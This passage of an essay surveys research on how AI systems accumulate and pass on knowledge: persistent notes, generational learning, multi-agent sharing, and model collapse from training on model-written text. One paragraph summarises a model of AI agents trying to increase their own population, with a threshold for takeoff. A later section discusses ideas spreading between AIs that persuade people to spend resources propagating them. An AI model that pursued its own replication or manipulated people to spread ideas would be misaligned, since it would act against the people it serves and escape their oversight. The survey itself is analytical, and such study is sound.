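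Newer models may use notes better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a file for lasting notes improved Fable 5's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved the earlier Opus 4.8's. This evidence comes from one game, tested by the company that sells the model, but it fits the suspicion that a more capable mind gains more from the same way of passing on knowledge. If so, improvements in capability and in transmission multiply each other.

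None of these tests changed a model's weights while it was in use. The obstacle researchers mention most is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it already knew. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in the claim as well as expertise. Until such agents do well in tests like these, the lasting learning that researchers have measured in deployed systems consists of text that the model rereads.

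### Accumulation across generations

An earlier experiment showed that artificial learners can build on their predecessors' knowledge. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained small networks by reinforcement learning to memorise a string of digits, find goals on a grid in the right order, and plan a short route through cities whose positions they couldn't fully see. Each new learner shared its simulated world with the best learner of the previous generation and could watch it act, but got no reward for imitation itself. The older learner was visible less and less often, so the new one had to manage alone by the end.

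In one version, each generation was a complete training run that began from random weights. On the digit task, learners that had watched one previous generation did better than a single learner that trained for the length of five generations. The single learner settled too early on what it had learned first. Resetting part of its network helped, and combining resets with generations helped more. Starting again can therefore be an advantage, and a system that never forgets might not get that benefit.

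On the route task, two generations beat a single learner given five generations' worth of training, but later generations improved much less. This is closer to a higher ceiling on performance than to a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. Cook and colleagues also chose the best learner in each generation to teach the next, which probably explains some of the gain. Their networks were tiny compared with language models, so although the experiment demonstrates the mechanism, we can't infer from it how much the mechanism would add to a modern system.

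### Do research agents improve with practice?

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, asked a similar question about modern AI agents. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, and the other started each problem afresh. After a quarter of the time, the versions with experience were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

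| Agent | Lead averaged over the whole period | Difference in final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Most of the large leads came from reaching a working solution sooner. An agent scored zero until it had one, and experience let Kimi K3 produce one 9.2 minutes earlier, which is 31% of the period. At Kimi K3's usual final score of about 73, that extra time would add roughly 22 points, equal to its whole lead. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of both an earlier and a better first solution, no agent kept an advantage, so experience didn't make the agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

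The two strongest agents gained least in their final answers, perhaps because these problems have a maximum score that a strong agent can get close to without help. A long game like *Slay the Spire* leaves more to learn, which may be why Anthropic's result for it seems to conflict with this one.

Qin and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of knowledge from that of continuity. Agents wrote cards that recorded what they had found, how confident they were and when the lesson applied. A fresh copy then received relevant cards, cards from an unrelated series, or none. Relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution than unrelated cards did, but slowed their later search. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. In one case, very specific cards kept it working on a weaker type of model.

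These tests are short, and Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. On the artificial problems, where the useful patterns were known to recur, four of the five agents had a larger lead on later problems than on the first. The clear result so far is a faster start, though a series of a hundred problems might show real accumulation.

### Do groups beat agents working alone?

Twenty agents can work on a problem separately, with somebody choosing the best answer at the end, or they can share discoveries as they go. A fair comparison has to give both arrangements the same computing power, because reading messages uses some of it. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compares the two and finds that communication helps most when the agents have enough computing power to build on each other's work and an objective way to check whether a discovery is an improvement,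 such as completing a level of a game. The paper also cites earlier studies in which several models debated a question and often did no better than one model reasoning step by step, despite using much more computation.

The tokens spent on reading explain part of this. Suppose each agent can process 100,000 tokens and writes a report of 5,000. In a group of 5, reading everyone else's report takes a fifth of an agent's tokens. In a group of 21, it takes all of them and leaves none for new work. Human learners face the same limit in Mesoudi's model. AI developers can postpone it with shorter reports, larger token limits or a new round of training, but they can't expect progress to keep rising with the number of agents if every agent reads every report.

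The agents also need to be working on related problems. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), five agents each investigate eight unknown functions with a limited number of queries. In some runs they all have the same functions, and in others the functions differ. If each agent has eight queries, five agents with the same functions can pool forty useful results, while agents with unrelated functions have only their own eight. The study's main finding is that frontier LLM agents communicate voluntarily, much as humans do in social learning. This removes one obstacle to sharing knowledge, but agents that specialize in different problems may still have little useful information to exchange.

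Developers can also control which AI systems receive which discoveries. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) does this with simulated players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. A group's score is the number of different elements its players have found, so duplicate discoveries add nothing. The game is a good test of how to direct discoveries through a group. But it has only 720 elements, so every group's score must eventually level off, and it can't show whether better sharing permanently raises the rate of discovery.

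*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models how having more agents might help over a longer period. Its agents try to increase their own population, and their chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the work they can combine. If they divide the search and pool the results, combined work grows in proportion to their number, N. If they can also reuse each other's discoveries, it can grow with N². Since log(N²) = 2 log(N), reuse doubles the gain from a tenfold increase in agents, but each further gain of the same size still requires ten times as many agents. The model has a population threshold for takeoff, much as Henrich's equation has a minimum population for keeping a skill. The position of the threshold is speculative because the logarithmic relationship is based partly on OpenAI's results on mathematics problems, a different task from expanding a population.

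Together, these studies suggest that agents gain from sharing knowledge when they can check their results. None has yet found a group whose rate of discovery keeps rising because its members share knowledge better. Most of the tasks are too short, or have too low a maximum score, for such an effect to appear.

### Henrich's reservations

Henrich told Patel that AI had great potential to enlarge the collective brain, but worried that perfect copying would remove things that had helped people innovate. Many inventions began as mistakes in copying, and others depended on chance meetings. He cited a study of Silicon Valley in which companies were more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees went to the same coffee shops.

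Deliberate variation is a good answer to the worry about mistakes. Language models already choose words partly at random, and a developer can increase the randomness or alter copies in other ways. Suppose one change in a thousand is useful and the rest do harm. A potter who tries changes at random will ruin a lot of pots, but an AI developer can try a different change on each of a thousand copies, with a 63% chance that at least one helps, then delete the failures and keep the original. To do this, the developer needs a reliable test of which copies are better.

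The experiment by Cook and colleagues gives Henrich some support. On the digit task, learners trained with very accurate teachers later accumulated less, apparently because they relied on the teacher too much and explored too little. Very inaccurate teachers did not help either. Teachers' errors helped by making learners more independent. This benefit is different from that of a lucky mistake, but a developer could also provide it by choosing how accurate the teachers are.

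On chance meetings, Patel replied that AIs could in effect meet everybody at once. But a meeting is useful only if those who meet know different things. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. Ten copies that think identically still have only a 10% chance. Copies with different experience or training would do better, and keeping them apart for a while might help, as it did for the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Variants of one model may still share blind spots if nobody thought to vary what causes them.

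Henrich's point about shocks is harder to answer. Wars, epidemics and bad weather force people to solve new problems and bring new information into a society. A developer can invent artificial shocks, but only ones that a person or an AI can imagine. A population cut off from the outside world can't learn that a new crop disease has arrived, however varied its members are. AIs that work for millions of people and run experiments would meet plenty of real surprises, so the main difficulty is keeping what each copy learns from them, which present systems do poorly.

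Henrich also pointed out that some of history's most important innovations were institutions, such as religions that helped strangers cooperate and marriage rules that changed how European families worked. Nobody designed these for their eventual effects, and Henrich wasn't sure an AI would have thought of them. Patel answered that AIs could try far more cultures and copy the successful ones exactly. This works best when results appear quickly. A rocket company learns within weeks whether an engine works, but a marriage rule may take centuries to change an economy. Running a thousand societies at once doesn't shorten that wait, though a sufficiently accurate simulation might.

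When Patel described copying a whole company, Henrich objected that a culture that works now may fail a decade later because conditions have changed. Henrich then suggested keeping many different versions as a remedy, so their views ended up fairly close. Variation answers most of the objection to exact copying, provided that developers are willing to pay for versions that look worse today.

### Training on model-written text

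When models share knowledge through training, they may also learn each other's errors. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. The models got worse, losing rare material first, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

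As a simplified example, suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from a thousand sentences written by the previous model, then mentions the disease at the same rate as those sentences did. There is a 37% chance that the disease is missing from the first thousand sentences, and an 84% chance that it has disappeared after ten rounds. Once it is gone, the process cannot bring it back. A single line of potters can lose a glaze in the same way.

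Keeping the original data largely solves this problem. When Shumailov's team kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In the simple statistical model they analysed, the error grew with every round when data was replaced, but stayed below about 1.64 times its starting level when data accumulated. Developers normally keep their old data, so the endless decline in the original experiment is a poor forecast for them.

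Progress also depends on somebody selecting the better outputs, as in Byrnes's account of culture. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 86% of the accepted answers will be right, so the next model can learn from answers much better than the last model's average. If the checker accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, only 40% of the accepted answers would be right. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that even imperfect checks could prevent the degradation.

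According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data (training data generated by a computer) "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations from experience. This seems right for questions that only real-world evidence can answer, such as how a new drug affects patients. It is less convincing for mathematics, where a model can learn from its own checked proofs.

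### When ideas no longer need people

Selection can also favour the wrong ideas. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) argues that ideas spread because they are good at getting copied, whether or not they are good for anybody. Until now, the harm was limited because ideas needed living people to carry them. For example, in 1856 many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa came to believe a prophecy that if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out with the community that held it.

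If ideas can spread from AI to AI, this limit no longer applies. Kulveit compares such ideas to a virus that lives mainly in one species and sometimes infects another. Killing the second species does little harm to the virus. Kulveit thinks the more likely danger is ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading those ideas.

In a harmless early case in 2024, Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stay on, which it had taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about the result. AIs then cited the article when they recommended glue, so the error had returned to AIs with a more respectable source than the joke.

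One commenter objected that most of the world's ideas don't need the Xhosa to spread them either, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Another added that an idea's not depending on people is no particular reason to expect it to harm them. These replies show that Kulveit has described the loss of a safeguard, not a force that pushes ideas towards harm. Competition for people's money or attention could be such a force, but it is unclear how strong it would be.

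Even if the worst outcome never happens, AIs could pass on far more than humans do and still add little to useful knowledge, if the ideas that spread best are the ones other AIs are most inclined to repeat. This risk is smaller in engineering, where a bad design fails no matter who recommends it, than in politics or morals, where a mistaken idea can spread for decades before anything tests it.
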